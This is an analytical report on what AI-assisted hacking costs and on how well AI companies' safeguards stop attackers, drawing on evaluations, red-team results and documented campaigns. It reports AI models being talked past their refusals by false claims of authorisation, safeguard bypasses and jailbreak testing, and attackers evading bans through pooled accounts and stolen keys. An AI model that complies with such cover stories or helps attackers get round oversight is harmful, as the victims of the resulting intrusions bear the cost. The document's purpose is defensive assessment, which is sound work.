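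A hacker who has already paid the fixed costs can add another company to the target list for $4.17. If a successful attack brings in $250 on average, adding the company is worthwhile when the chance of success is at least 1.7% ($4.17 divided by $250).

By comparison, if a person spent 23 hours on a website and valued their time at $30 an hour, the attack would cost them $690. They would lose money on a victim worth $250 even if success were certain. An agent makes the same victim worth a try, so firms like Tarn Valves can no longer count on being too small to attack.

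### How far a bigger budget gets an agent

Getting through a company's internal network usually takes more steps than attacking its public website. The best public evidence on the cost comes from AISI's tests on simulated networks. One of these networks, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and completing the attack requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The AI agent starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the initial break-in.

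Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in three of ten runs, each limited to 100 million tokens, and completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

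If each run cost $100, an attacker who succeeded in three runs out of ten would spend about $333 per network taken over. With six successes in ten, the figure would fall to about $167. An improved version of the same model could therefore halve the attacker's cost per network even if token prices stayed the same.

An attacker can also raise the success rate by allowing more tokens per attempt, though with diminishing returns. In a study by AISI and Irregular, about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. They give the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million.

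The smaller budget in that illustration uses fewer tokens per success. At a 5% success rate, an attacker needs 20 attempts for each success, or 40 million tokens. At 30%, the attacker needs about 3.3 attempts and up to 167 million tokens, though less in practice because successful runs stop early. The small budget suits a gang that has thousands of possible victims and can accept missing most of them, while the large one suits a state group that needs access to one particular shipyard.

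Very small budgets are also wasteful, because they produce hardly any successes. In tests by AISI and Irregular, the cost per success fell as the budget grew, then rose again as more of the money went on runs that had already gone wrong.

Some models gain little from a bigger token budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on The Last Ones. Three were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had stopped making progress well short of the end, apparently because it was not capable enough. The newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off near the maximum score.

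McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more of a separate set of 71 short hacking exercises, solved them more consistently, and needed fewer tokens for those they could solve. The first two changes raise p and the third lowers c, so all three make attacks cheaper. Token savings were less consistent in other subjects, such as mathematics.

Long attacks are disproportionately expensive. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that AISI compared how long people take on 289 programming and hacking tasks with how many tokens AI agents use on them. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes an expert a minute, millions on an hour's task and billions on a week's. A 40-hour task therefore takes roughly a thousand times as many tokens as a one-hour task. At the price AISI gave for Claude Opus,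 a million tokens cost 85 cents and a billion cost $850. An attack that would take an expert a week might therefore cost a few thousand dollars per attempt, which is too much to spend on most small victims but worth spending for a large ransom.

### Networks with and without defenders

These prices come from undefended networks. AISI's simulations had no security staff or defensive software, and the agents were not penalised for setting off alarms. In the tests that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, the agents also learned whether they had completed the task. Real attackers often get less reliable feedback, and AISI found that extra computing hardly helps when feedback is missing or slow.

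*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI attackers in simulated networks with and without AI defenders. Without defenders, the attackers succeeded between 41% and 100% of the time, depending on the test. With defenders, they succeeded between 0% and 55% of the time. In a military scenario with about 15 machines, the defending agent kept the attacker out of all of them. In a company network, the attacker took three times as long to get in and compromised 45% fewer machines.

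Defenders can change both the cost of an attempt (c) and its chance of success (p). If an attempt on an undefended network costs $85 and succeeds 60% of the time, each success costs the attacker $142 on average (c/p). Tripling the cost of an attempt and halving the success rate raises that to $850. An attacker who sets off an alarm may also have to replace servers and tools, and token counts don't include those costs.

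AISI's later tests included a more difficult target, a hardened network called Zero Energy. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with an unrelated technical fault stopping its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9 reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing.

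Because the success rate was 100%, the cost per success is the cost of one run. Breaking into a hardened network therefore cost about as much as breaking into a typical website in the NorForge case. This comparison favours the attacker, because the $50 figure is for the quickest run and the test conditions favoured the model. Even so, Britain's NCSC responded that organisations must reassess their resilience, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

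GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes on Zero Energy, so its cost per success can't be calculated. The cost of attacking a hard target may therefore drop suddenly. An attacker may be unable to get in for any realistic sum with one model, then get in for about $50 with the next. A company that relies on being too expensive to attack could lose that protection with a single model release.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones in tests on real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. If an attempt cost the same with both models, the cost per success on the hard challenges fell by more than half. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges, which Irregular calls elite, so good results on one simulated network don't mean that every hard target is now cheap to attack.

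### The price of an unknown flaw

An attacker facing a fully updated network may need a zero-day. According to Check Point Research, Claude Mythos Preview used roughly $20,000 of computing in the spring of 2026 to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

That was the cost of the whole search. The run that found the flaw would have cost much less. Suppose, for illustration, that the search consisted of 1,000 runs at $20 each and only one succeeded. The attacker would have needed a budget of $20,000, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. It would be true that AI had found a 27-year-old flaw for $20, but that figure would leave out the other 999 runs. Similarly, the hacker in the NorForge case paid about $50 for each break-in, not $4.17. If the other runs had found further flaws, it would be fair to divide the total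 cost among all the flaws found.

The search is a fixed cost, because an attacker pays for it once and can then use the flaw against everyone who runs the software. A $20,000 search adds $200 to each break-in if the attacker gets into 100 companies, but the full $20,000 if the attacker wants only one. An attacker can avoid the search by studying newly released updates, as exploit_agent did, but then has to reach victims before they install the updates.

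A zero-day also loses its value once somebody notices it and the software's maker fixes it. This gives criminals a reason to attack many companies quickly, as the group behind the zero-day that Google reported in May had planned to do. Spies have more reason to save a flaw for a few important targets, so they pay far more per target, though $20,000 is small compared with the salaries of a team of specialists.

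After finding a flaw, an attacker still needs a working exploit, and models can differ widely in their ability to produce one. On the same set of tests with the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181. If both used similar amounts of computing at similar prices, each exploit cost about 90 times less with Mythos Preview.

An old flaw can cost less than $20,000 to find. Check Point Research also describes a researcher with ordinary paid access to Claude who found a 13-year-old flaw in ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between business applications. The researcher credited Claude with about 80% of the work and did the rest by hand. Flaws in OpenBSD may be unusually expensive to find, and a flaw in neglected business software could cost much less.

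### What falling prices change

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. If hacking costs fell at the same rate, the tokens for each break-in in the NorForge case would cost less than $4 a year later, down from $50, and the search that found the OpenBSD flaw would cost about $1,500.

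The total cost of an attack would fall much less. With the assumed $10,000 of fixed costs, the cost per break-in would fall from $150 to about $104, and after another year it would still be just over $100. Any further large saving would have to come from the fixed costs, which might fall if agents take over more of the preparation.

The 13-fold estimate is an average, and individual cases can be far from it. In Epoch AI's example, scoring 75% on a science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question, a 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year.

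AISI's comparison of models gives some evidence about hacking in particular. GLM-5.2 did about as well on short hacking exercises as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. On exercises that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per exercise and Opus $15.17, a 2.5-fold saving. This is close to the 2.4-fold saving that Epoch AI's rate would predict over four months.

DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on the same kind of exercise five months after that model's release, and cost 28 cents compared with $12.50 for Opus. This 45-fold drop is far more than the trend would predict. But on The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. A $1.19 run is of little use to an attacker if the agent gets stuck early. The price of short, easy hacking tasks has clearly fallen, but the evidence that long attacks have become cheaper is weaker.

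A benchmark trend may also not carry over for a more basic reason: a benchmark's questions stay the same from year to year, while companies install updates, replace old software and set up their own AI agents to watch for intruders. If tokens became 13 times cheaper but the success rate on shopping sites fell from 8.3% to 0.64%, the cost per break-in would still be $50. Defenders may not improve that quickly, and many haven't kept up with ordinary updates, but token prices alone aren't enough to tell whether attackers or defenders are gaining ground.

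The trend also applies only to abilities that models already have. An attacker who needs an ability that only the newest model has must pay that model's price. Attackers may also spend the savings on more attacks. A gang with a budget of $5,000 could use cheaper tokens to try 13 times as many sites, which would leave its bill unchanged and increase the number of victims.

### Where cost is still a limit

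Token costs are no longer a serious obstacle for criminals who attack large numbers of poorly protected websites. At about $4 a site, they can afford to fail eleven times out of twelve. They are more likely to give up because the victims have little worth stealing or because selling what they steal takes too much work. Fixed costs still matter for beginners with few targets, especially if they can't get a free harness to work.

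Cost matters more to a criminal who wants to extort a well-defended company. Suppose each attempt costs $2,000, including replacements for the servers that defenders block, and one attempt in 100 succeeds. Each successful break-in then costs $200,000 on average. A gang that earns $50,000 from the average victim would lose money, while one that earns $1 million would profit. Cost therefore mostly protects organisations that would earn an attacker less than the break-in costs. It protects a large bank much less than a small manufacturer with equally good security.

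These calculations apply to attacks on a long list of companies, not to repeated attacks on one. A success rate of 8.3% means that about one company in twelve has a weakness the agent can find, not that twelve attempts on Tarn will produce a break-in. If Tarn has installed its updates, the twelfth attempt may well fail for the same reason as the first. Cheap tokens make it more likely that an agent will try Tarn's login page, but they don't restore a flaw that an update has removed.

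State groups have the least reason to worry about the cost of tokens. Even a few thousand dollars per attempt is less than a team of specialists costs in a week. The total might eventually matter to a group watching hundreds of well-defended networks for months, but its bigger worry is being discovered, and cheaper tokens don't reduce that risk.

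## Testing whether AI companies' safeguards stop attackers

An attacker who can afford the tokens still needs a model that will do the work. If a criminal wants an exploit for the remote-access software at Tarn Valves, the company that runs the model has several chances to intervene, some before the criminal types anything and some only after the break-in.

| Safeguard | When it acts | How it can fail |
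|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | When the model answers a request | The model believes a false explanation |
| Automatic detection | During the conversation | It misses a harmful request or blocks a harmless one |
| Investigation and bans | After suspicious activity | The attacker already has the data, or opens a new account |
| Identity checks | Before a customer gets looser safeguards | The customer misuses the access, or a thief steals it |
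| Holding back the strongest models | At release | The models on general sale are good enough for the attack |

Trained refusal is part of the model itself, which developers train to decline harmful requests. But the model has little information beyond the conversation. If a user claims to work for Tarn's security team, for example, the model can't check with Tarn.

Automatic detection relies on classifiers, separate AI systems that sort harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains how they work in Claude Fable 5.1, which the company released in September. A detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The probe sends any conversation that seems related to hacking to a second language model for examination. The system then combines the two results to decide whether to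 block.

On most of Anthropic's interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles requests that the classifiers block from reaching Fable 5.1. The classifiers intervened throughout Anthropic's hacking tests, so the company concluded that Fable 5.1 gives an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8 would. A blocked attacker therefore still has an assistant, but a weaker one. The difference can be large. With its safeguards off, the model behind Fable 5.1 built a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on an old version of the Firefox browser. Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8, did so in 131.

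Investigators have an advantage over a classifier that judges a single request, because they can combine evidence from many requests. Suppose a detector has an independent 5% chance of noticing each of an attacker's requests. Over 50 requests, it has a 92% chance of noticing at least one, and an agent may send thousands. According to Anthropic, the attackers in the GTG-1002 spying campaign used a cover story to get past Claude's refusals, but their sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

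### The same request from Tarn and from its attacker

Tarn's IT staff and an attacker might both ask a model, in the same words, to demonstrate that Tarn's remote-access software is exploitable. The requests differ in who sent them and with whose permission, so reading them more skilfully will not solve this dual-use problem.

Anthropic trains its classifiers to sort security work into four categories:

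- **Prohibited.** Ransomware, other malware and the theft of data offer far more to attackers than to defenders, so the classifiers should always block them.
- **High-risk dual use.** Writing exploits, lateral movement and penetration testing are everyday work for professional testers. The classifiers block them for ordinary customers anyway.
- **Low-risk dual use.** This includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
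- **Benign.** Installing updates, analysing logs and responding to break-ins should go through, and a block here is a false alarm.

Anthropic blocks so much of the third category on purpose. It sets its classifiers to allow only requests that look clearly safe, and calls the probably harmless requests this blocks a "safety margin". Suppose a company receives 100,000 security requests a day, 1,000 of them from attackers.

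| Setting | Attackers' requests blocked | Defenders' requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin | 900 of 1,000 | 1,980 of 99,000 |
| Wide margin | 990 of 1,000 | 9,900 of 99,000 |

The wide margin blocks another 90 requests from attackers, but also another 7,920 from defenders, or 88 for each extra attacker request. Even with the narrow margin, more than two thirds of the blocked requests come from defenders, because there are so many more of them. The trade-off could still be worthwhile if a blocked defender loses ten minutes and a blocked attacker loses the whole attack. It is less worthwhile when the defender is in the middle of an emergency, as Hugging Face was when commercial models refused to analyse its attack logs.

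Defenders have complained for months that safeguards interrupt their work. In April, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Claude Code was interrupting security researchers' work on exploits. Once the system flagged something in a conversation, it could reject even a simple follow-up, and the researchers had to start again. The safeguards also affect other customers. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, noted that they lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by 5.1 points on tasks unrelated to hacking.

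A company can reduce the conflict by looking for features of a request that suggest good intentions. Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 search for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, because it considers searching compiled programs more often an attacker's technique. Tarn's programmers have the source code for Tarn's software, which outsiders usually don't. The rule works less well for open-source software, because attackers can read that code too. The zero-day that Google reported in May was in an open-source tool.

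The trade-off became a political matter in June 2026. Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of an earlier model, Fable 5, and got it to identify several software flaws and write code demonstrating one. After the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended its two newest models for almost three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every other model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming.

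Anthropic had an interest in calling the bypass minor, but its comparison with other models is the right kind of evidence, and outsiders can repeat it with the models on general sale. If the comparison is correct, closing the gap gave defenders more false alarms without blocking anything attackers couldn't already get elsewhere. A headline like "Researchers bypass AI safeguards" can be true but misleading, because the bypass may yield only what a weaker model would have provided on request.

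### Checking the customer

Because a classifier can't detect who has permission, providers have begun to check customers. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced one model under two names. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strict safeguards for hacking and biology. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply for it. For security work, they apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three levels.

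| Level | Main uses | Who can apply | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 |

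Applicants must prove their identity, and those who want to carry out attacks professionally must also show evidence of their work or qualifications. Some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, remain forbidden at every level. Anthropic normally keeps members' data to check for misuse, and it can withdraw access at any time.

This gives the AI company a claim that somebody has checked, which a model can't get from a conversation. But the check covers the customer, not each target. An approved tester who attacks a business without its consent would send much the same commands as one with a signed contract, so monitoring after approval still matters.

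A thief who steals a security firm's API key could also get the firm's looser safeguards and benefit from its reputation. The programme therefore requires members to replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. These rules would have made it harder for the hacker to work for a month on stolen keys, but a week is still more than enough time for an agent to break into a website.

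Some honest testers will miss out on access. Anthropic aims to answer Red Team applications within two weeks but warns that high demand is causing delays. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* adds that the company considers an applicant's legal environment, whether somebody could compel the applicant to hand over access, and whether the applicant mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. A competent firm could fail on any of these criteria without having done anything wrong.

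Any business on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also use the strong model, Mythos 5.2, to scan its code without joining the programme (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The scans run through a product called Claude Security, which helps customers find and fix flaws but doesn't give them a general-purpose hacking agent.

OpenAI likewise offers trusted access for security work, and invited defenders to apply for it when it disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. Google's published cases show more of what happens after misuse, when the company disables accounts that hackers have used, as it did in response to the PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY malware.

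### What the tests found

Companies usually test each layer of safeguards separately, and the results are easy to mix up. Anthropic measured Fable 5.1's trained refusals without the classifiers. Through the API, with no standing instructions, the model avoided giving harmful help in response to 94.67% of harmful requests. In the claude.ai chat app, where Anthropic supplies safety instructions, the figure was 99.53%. The model refused none of the harmless requests through the API and 0.34% of them in the app. The requests came from 16 areas of the company's usage policy, including illegal drugs and violence, so these percentages don't measure how the model handles hacking requests alone.

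A success rate per request also makes a safeguard look more effective than it is, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5.33% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 42% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that has refused a request will often refuse it again, but an attacker who keeps trying will usually have a better chance than the single-request rate.

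The classifiers did better than the trained refusals. On Anthropic's test of harmful hacking requests, Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top of the scale. Anthropic defined the categories and trained the classifiers to recognise them, so the result mostly shows that they work on the kinds of requests they were trained to catch. To measure false alarms, the company sampled security-related traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 had, but more than Opus 5 did.

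In early testing of Fable 5.2, Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer blocks for hacking than with Fable 5.1, and about 55% fewer blocks overall, Pogorelec reports. Fewer blocks could mean that the classifier is more accurate or that it is more lenient. Suppose the old version blocked 1,000 requests, 100 of them from attackers, and the new one blocks 400. If those 400 include all 100 requests from attackers, false alarms have fallen from 900 to 300 and no more attackers get through than before. If they include only 40, the new version lets through 60 requests from attackers that the old one blocked, and it is less strict without being more accurate. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would rule out the second possibility, but the number of blocks isn't enough to confirm that claim.

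Expert attacks are a harder test because the testers look for requests the designers didn't think of. Three outside organisations attacked Fable 5.1 before its release.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak and no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | More than 6,700 prompts | Nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon |
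| Gray Swan | An automated attacker on 24 pieces of flawed code and 200 questions | No working exploits, and useful answers to two questions |

A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, while a narrow one unlocks only a particular task. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible narrow jailbreaks. Anthropic reviewed them and found that one involved only permitted work and six had produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers obtained an exploit, but a weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as well unaided. It may be right, but it is assessing its own product, and an attacker can use an exploit regardless of which model supplied the critical steps.

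Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak in 74 hours of testing, which makes it hard to estimate how long finding one would take. If testers had the same chance of success in every hour and needed 25 hours on average, they would still have a 5% chance of finding none in 74 hours. The result therefore makes an average much below 25 hours unlikely, but it is consistent with an average of either 30 or 3,000 hours.

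A longer search that finds no jailbreak gives a higher minimum. Anthropic reported that the US government, the AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own teams had searched for a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 for thousands of hours in total without finding one. If "thousands" means 2,000, the same calculation gives a minimum average of about 670 hours. At $30 an hour, that is $20,000 of work, about what it cost to find the old flaw in OpenBSD. A criminal attacking a handful of shops would not spend that much, but a gang that sells jailbreaks could spread the cost over many buyers, at least until the provider noticed and blocked the technique.

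### What happened in real attacks

Safeguards appear to have done much worse in the documented attacks than in tests. The operators of GTG-1002 claimed to work for legitimate security firms, and Claude helped them attack about 30 organisations. The Aurora ransomware gang told its agent that it was running a test. In Mexico, Claude at first refused some of the attacker's requests but later complied, and the attacker breached government systems. False claims of authorisation have worked, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that attackers needed the weeks of expert effort that a universal jailbreak might take.

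Nobody has documented a jailbreak in the Bissa Scanner case. The criminal may not have needed one, because most of Claude's work on the scanner resembles ordinary programming. Refusals and classifiers designed to detect attacks could miss such work even if they performed perfectly in tests.

But the tests and the best-known attacks involve different safeguards. GTG-1002 dates from September 2025, and the Mexican campaign ended in February 2026. In June Guru and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had introduced automatic blocking of prohibited requests on its most capable models and was sending riskier dual-use work through its verification programme. The breach in Mexico is therefore poor evidence about Fable 5.2, whose test results don't excuse that breach.

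Some attackers still use Claude despite the newer safeguards. The hacker whose agents broke into more than 100 companies in autumn 2026 seemed to be using Claude Code for part of the work. The Aurora gang's agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much older model than Fable. Strict protection on the newest model does little to stop criminals who can manage with an older one. The companies also publish far more tests of their new releases than of the older models they still sell.

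Trained refusals also remain vulnerable to false claims of authorisation. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1, so the classifiers around it have to make up for that weakness.

BOSSAI is the clearest case in which refusals hindered an attacker. The refusals left the Taiwanese operator with less effective open-weight models, which weakened the attacks but did not prevent them. We know this only because Acronis could examine the operator's infrastructure.

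Most of the safeguards' successes are never made public. Imagine that 1,000 people try to use a model for hacking and 900 give up after a few refusals. The other 100 carry on, and investigators later expose 20 of them. The public would read the same 20 reports if only 100 people had tried and none had given up. So although published cases can prove that the safeguards sometimes fail, we can't use them to work out how often that happens.

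Counting bans as successes would be just as misleading. GTG-1002 had already broken into several organisations by the time Anthropic banned its accounts. The campaign in Mexico had run for weeks, and an outside security firm gave the first public account of it. A ban after a theft means the attacker was detected too late to protect that victim, though the ban may protect others.

The study of 832 banned accounts hints at how late some bans come. The typical account had used Claude for 16 different attack techniques. That number would presumably be much lower if Anthropic had stopped these people at their first harmful request. However, the study could only include accounts with enough activity to analyse, so it probably left out many that Anthropic had closed quickly.

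### Measuring deterrence

AI companies already hold much of the data needed to judge how well their safeguards work. Most usefully, they could report how many of the accounts that investigators judge to be malicious stopped after a block, how many tried again and how many eventually got what they wanted. They could also report the time from the first harmful request to each ban, and whether there was already a victim by then. If a growing share of bans came before any break-in, that would be good evidence of prevention.

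Those figures leave out attackers whom nobody noticed. To estimate how many malicious conversations it misses, a company could review a random sample of those its detectors passed as harmless. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 and find five that are part of an attack. If the company handles ten million such conversations a month, it is probably missing around 5,000 a month. The estimate would be rough, because five is a small number and a cover story can fool reviewers too, but counts of blocks or bans can't provide one. An outside body such as the AI Security Institute could do the sampling, since the company's own reviewers have a reason to find little.

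Investigators could test safeguards without relying on the companies by using transcripts recovered from servers that attackers left exposed. They could count the refusals and record whether the attacker then gave up on the step, did it by hand, reworded the request or changed models. Gambit had more than a thousand prompts from the Mexican case, which would be enough to start with. Attackers this careless are not typical, but investigators would be comparing refused and accepted requests from the same people.

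The best test could be to compare malicious use before and after a safeguard changes. Anthropic introduced automatic blocking on its most capable models first, so it could compare the change in malicious use of those models with the change on models without blocking. A fall only on the models with blocking would suggest that the blocking had an effect. If malicious use of the other models rose by the same amount, the attackers had probably just switched models.

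## Checking what a blocked attacker can use instead

Suppose a provider bans the criminal who has been using its model to attack Tarn Valves. The criminal could give up, but could also open another account, use somebody else's, pay for a criminal service that includes a model, or run an open-weight model privately. How much the ban hinders the attack depends on how much worse or more expensive these alternatives are.

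| Alternative | Who pays for the model | Who can see the activity | Main drawback for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or pooled accounts | The attacker, or the provider if the trial is free | The provider, under several names | Replacing banned accounts takes time |
| Stolen keys | The key's owner | The provider, under the owner's name | The owner may cancel the key at any moment |
| Criminal service | The buyer, through a fee | Whichever companies host the service's models | The service does only what its makers built it for |
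| Private open-weight model | The attacker, who needs the hardware | Nobody else | The model is weaker than the best closed ones |

### New and pooled accounts

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals and state-backed groups were seeking anonymous access to the best commercial models on a large scale. They used software to open accounts in bulk and to pool many accounts so that they work as one. Google gave two examples, both linked to China. UNC6201 tried to use a program that signs up for paid accounts and immediately cancels them. UNC5673, which has mainly targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, had tools for pooling Google, Anthropic and OpenAI accounts and sharing the cost. Groups also abused free trials, which left the providers paying for part of the work.

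A ban cuts off an attacker who has one account, but an attacker with a pool of forty loses only a fortieth of their access and carries on. Each account also handles only part of the attack, so it may look more like an ordinary customer's. But the accounts in a pool share equipment, and Google suggests that providers look for signs of this in their network data. Providers that find the shared connection can use one suspicious account to find the other thirty-nine.

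Google describes access on an "industrial" scale but doesn't say how many accounts were involved or which intrusions they supported. Its findings are better evidence of demand for closed models. Both groups could have downloaded an open-weight model but still went to the trouble of getting this access, which suggests that closed models were noticeably more useful to them in the spring of 2026. Much stronger open-weight models have come out since then, so this preference may have weakened.

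### Stolen keys

An attacker with a stolen API key doesn't have to register, and one with many stolen keys can switch to another when the provider cancels the first. Check Point Research found that the criminal behind Bissa Scanner had searched specifically for keys to at least eight AI services. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed to have tampered with several popular software projects. One was a program that companies use to connect to multiple AI providers, and Google warned that tampering with it could expose many customers' keys at once.

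When a hacker uses a stolen key, the key's owner gets the bill. The hacker who broke into more than 100 companies in autumn 2026 used about $5,000 worth of tokens. If those tokens had been charged to Tarn's account, and Tarn normally spent $300 a month on AI, somebody would probably have noticed within days. A company that spends $500,000 a month might have mistaken the extra 1% for ordinary growth.

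The key's owner may also be blamed, since the provider's records would show Tarn attacking a hundred companies. Check Point Research thinks this is one reason criminals want the keys. The provider might then ban Tarn, perhaps just when Tarn's staff needed a model to investigate the theft. Anyone about to name an account holder as the attacker should first check whether the requests came from the holder's usual addresses and resembled earlier use.

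The best-documented market in stolen access to AI services had little to do with hacking. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes Storm-2139, a network that collected customers' login details left exposed in public sources. Some members built tools to get around the services' safeguards, and others adapted the tools and sold access at various prices. The buyers mostly made sexual images, many of celebrities. A hacker could presumably have bought the same access, but Microsoft doesn't report any break-in by the buyers.

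Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and obtained a court order to seize a website the network relied on. In February 2025 it named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. By then members had begun to accuse one another, and some had published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Someone emailed the lawyers alleging that one access service had more than 3,500 users and that the network might be stealing millions of dollars' worth of computing. Suspected members sent several such emails to shift blame, so these figures are weak evidence.

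Microsoft believes the lawsuit was a powerful deterrent. It clearly frightened this network, but its customers may have gone to other sellers. The price of stolen access would be a better test, because a lasting rise after the seizure would suggest access had become scarcer.

### EvilTokens and its three models

Some criminals buy a finished service and never deal with an AI company. Cisco Talos reports that one such service, EvilTokens, costs $1,500 plus $500 a month, so the first year costs $7,500. Its phishing pages trick people into approving an attacker's login to their Microsoft 365 account. The service then analyses the stolen mailbox and proposes three frauds tailored to it.

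EvilTokens uses three models. A small version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, reads up to 5,000 emails and picks out account numbers, payments, deadlines and who reports to whom. A larger Llama drafts fraudulent emails in the victim's style. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, translates stolen emails for criminals who can't read the original language.

Check Point Research thinks this arrangement is deliberate. Reading thousands of emails requires a cheap model more than a highly capable one. Translation looks innocent, so EvilTokens' makers can use OpenAI's model for it and send the most incriminating writing to models that are less closely monitored. OpenAI would see only a customer translating business correspondence. If it closed the account, EvilTokens would lose that translation service but could still draft fraudulent messages.

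The Llama models run on a hosting company's machines, so that company could close the account too. An attacker can avoid outside monitoring of an open-weight model only by running it on a computer they control.

The makers of EvilTokens also supply the jailbreak. Even if finding it took $20,000 of expert work, 100 customers could cover that by paying $200 each, less than half of one month's fee.

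Flare's *What is EvilTokens?* cites 344 affected organisations that researchers have documented, but warns that some of the newer features are known only from the seller's claims. CyberScoop reported that EvilTokens' phishing attacks had risen by 1,380% in a year, with help from AI. AI may explain only part of that rise, because much of its use comes after the victim has lost control of the mailbox. Devendorf (2026), in *EvilTokens*, also describes AI summaries of stolen email as a service offered after a break-in. These summaries could increase the money attackers make from each mailbox without increasing the number of mailboxes they break into.

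AI may also help with the initial deception, since Microsoft has seen personalised messages in these campaigns that AI helped to write. But Cisco Talos recovered two messages from April 2026 that a person could easily have written. In both, the sender posed as a Wisconsin contractor and asked a life sciences company about unpaid invoices.

EvilTokens announced more AI features even after researchers had exposed it. Atos, an IT services company, has found another criminal platform with a built-in AI that searches stolen email for valuable conversations.

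### How far behind open-weight models are

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the files of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks. These had stronger security than The Last Ones, the network in AISI's earlier tests. On one of them, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The one-success difference could easily be luck. Neither model completed the attack on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network.

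In July AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It now believes the gap has broadly held. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached a similar figure using Epoch AI's index. The leading open-weight model on that index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

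Open-weight models can become more dangerous even if the gap between them and closed models stays the same, because both keep improving. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have already solved Zero Energy. If the gap stays at four to seven months, then by about the middle of 2027 anyone may be able to download a model that can solve it too.

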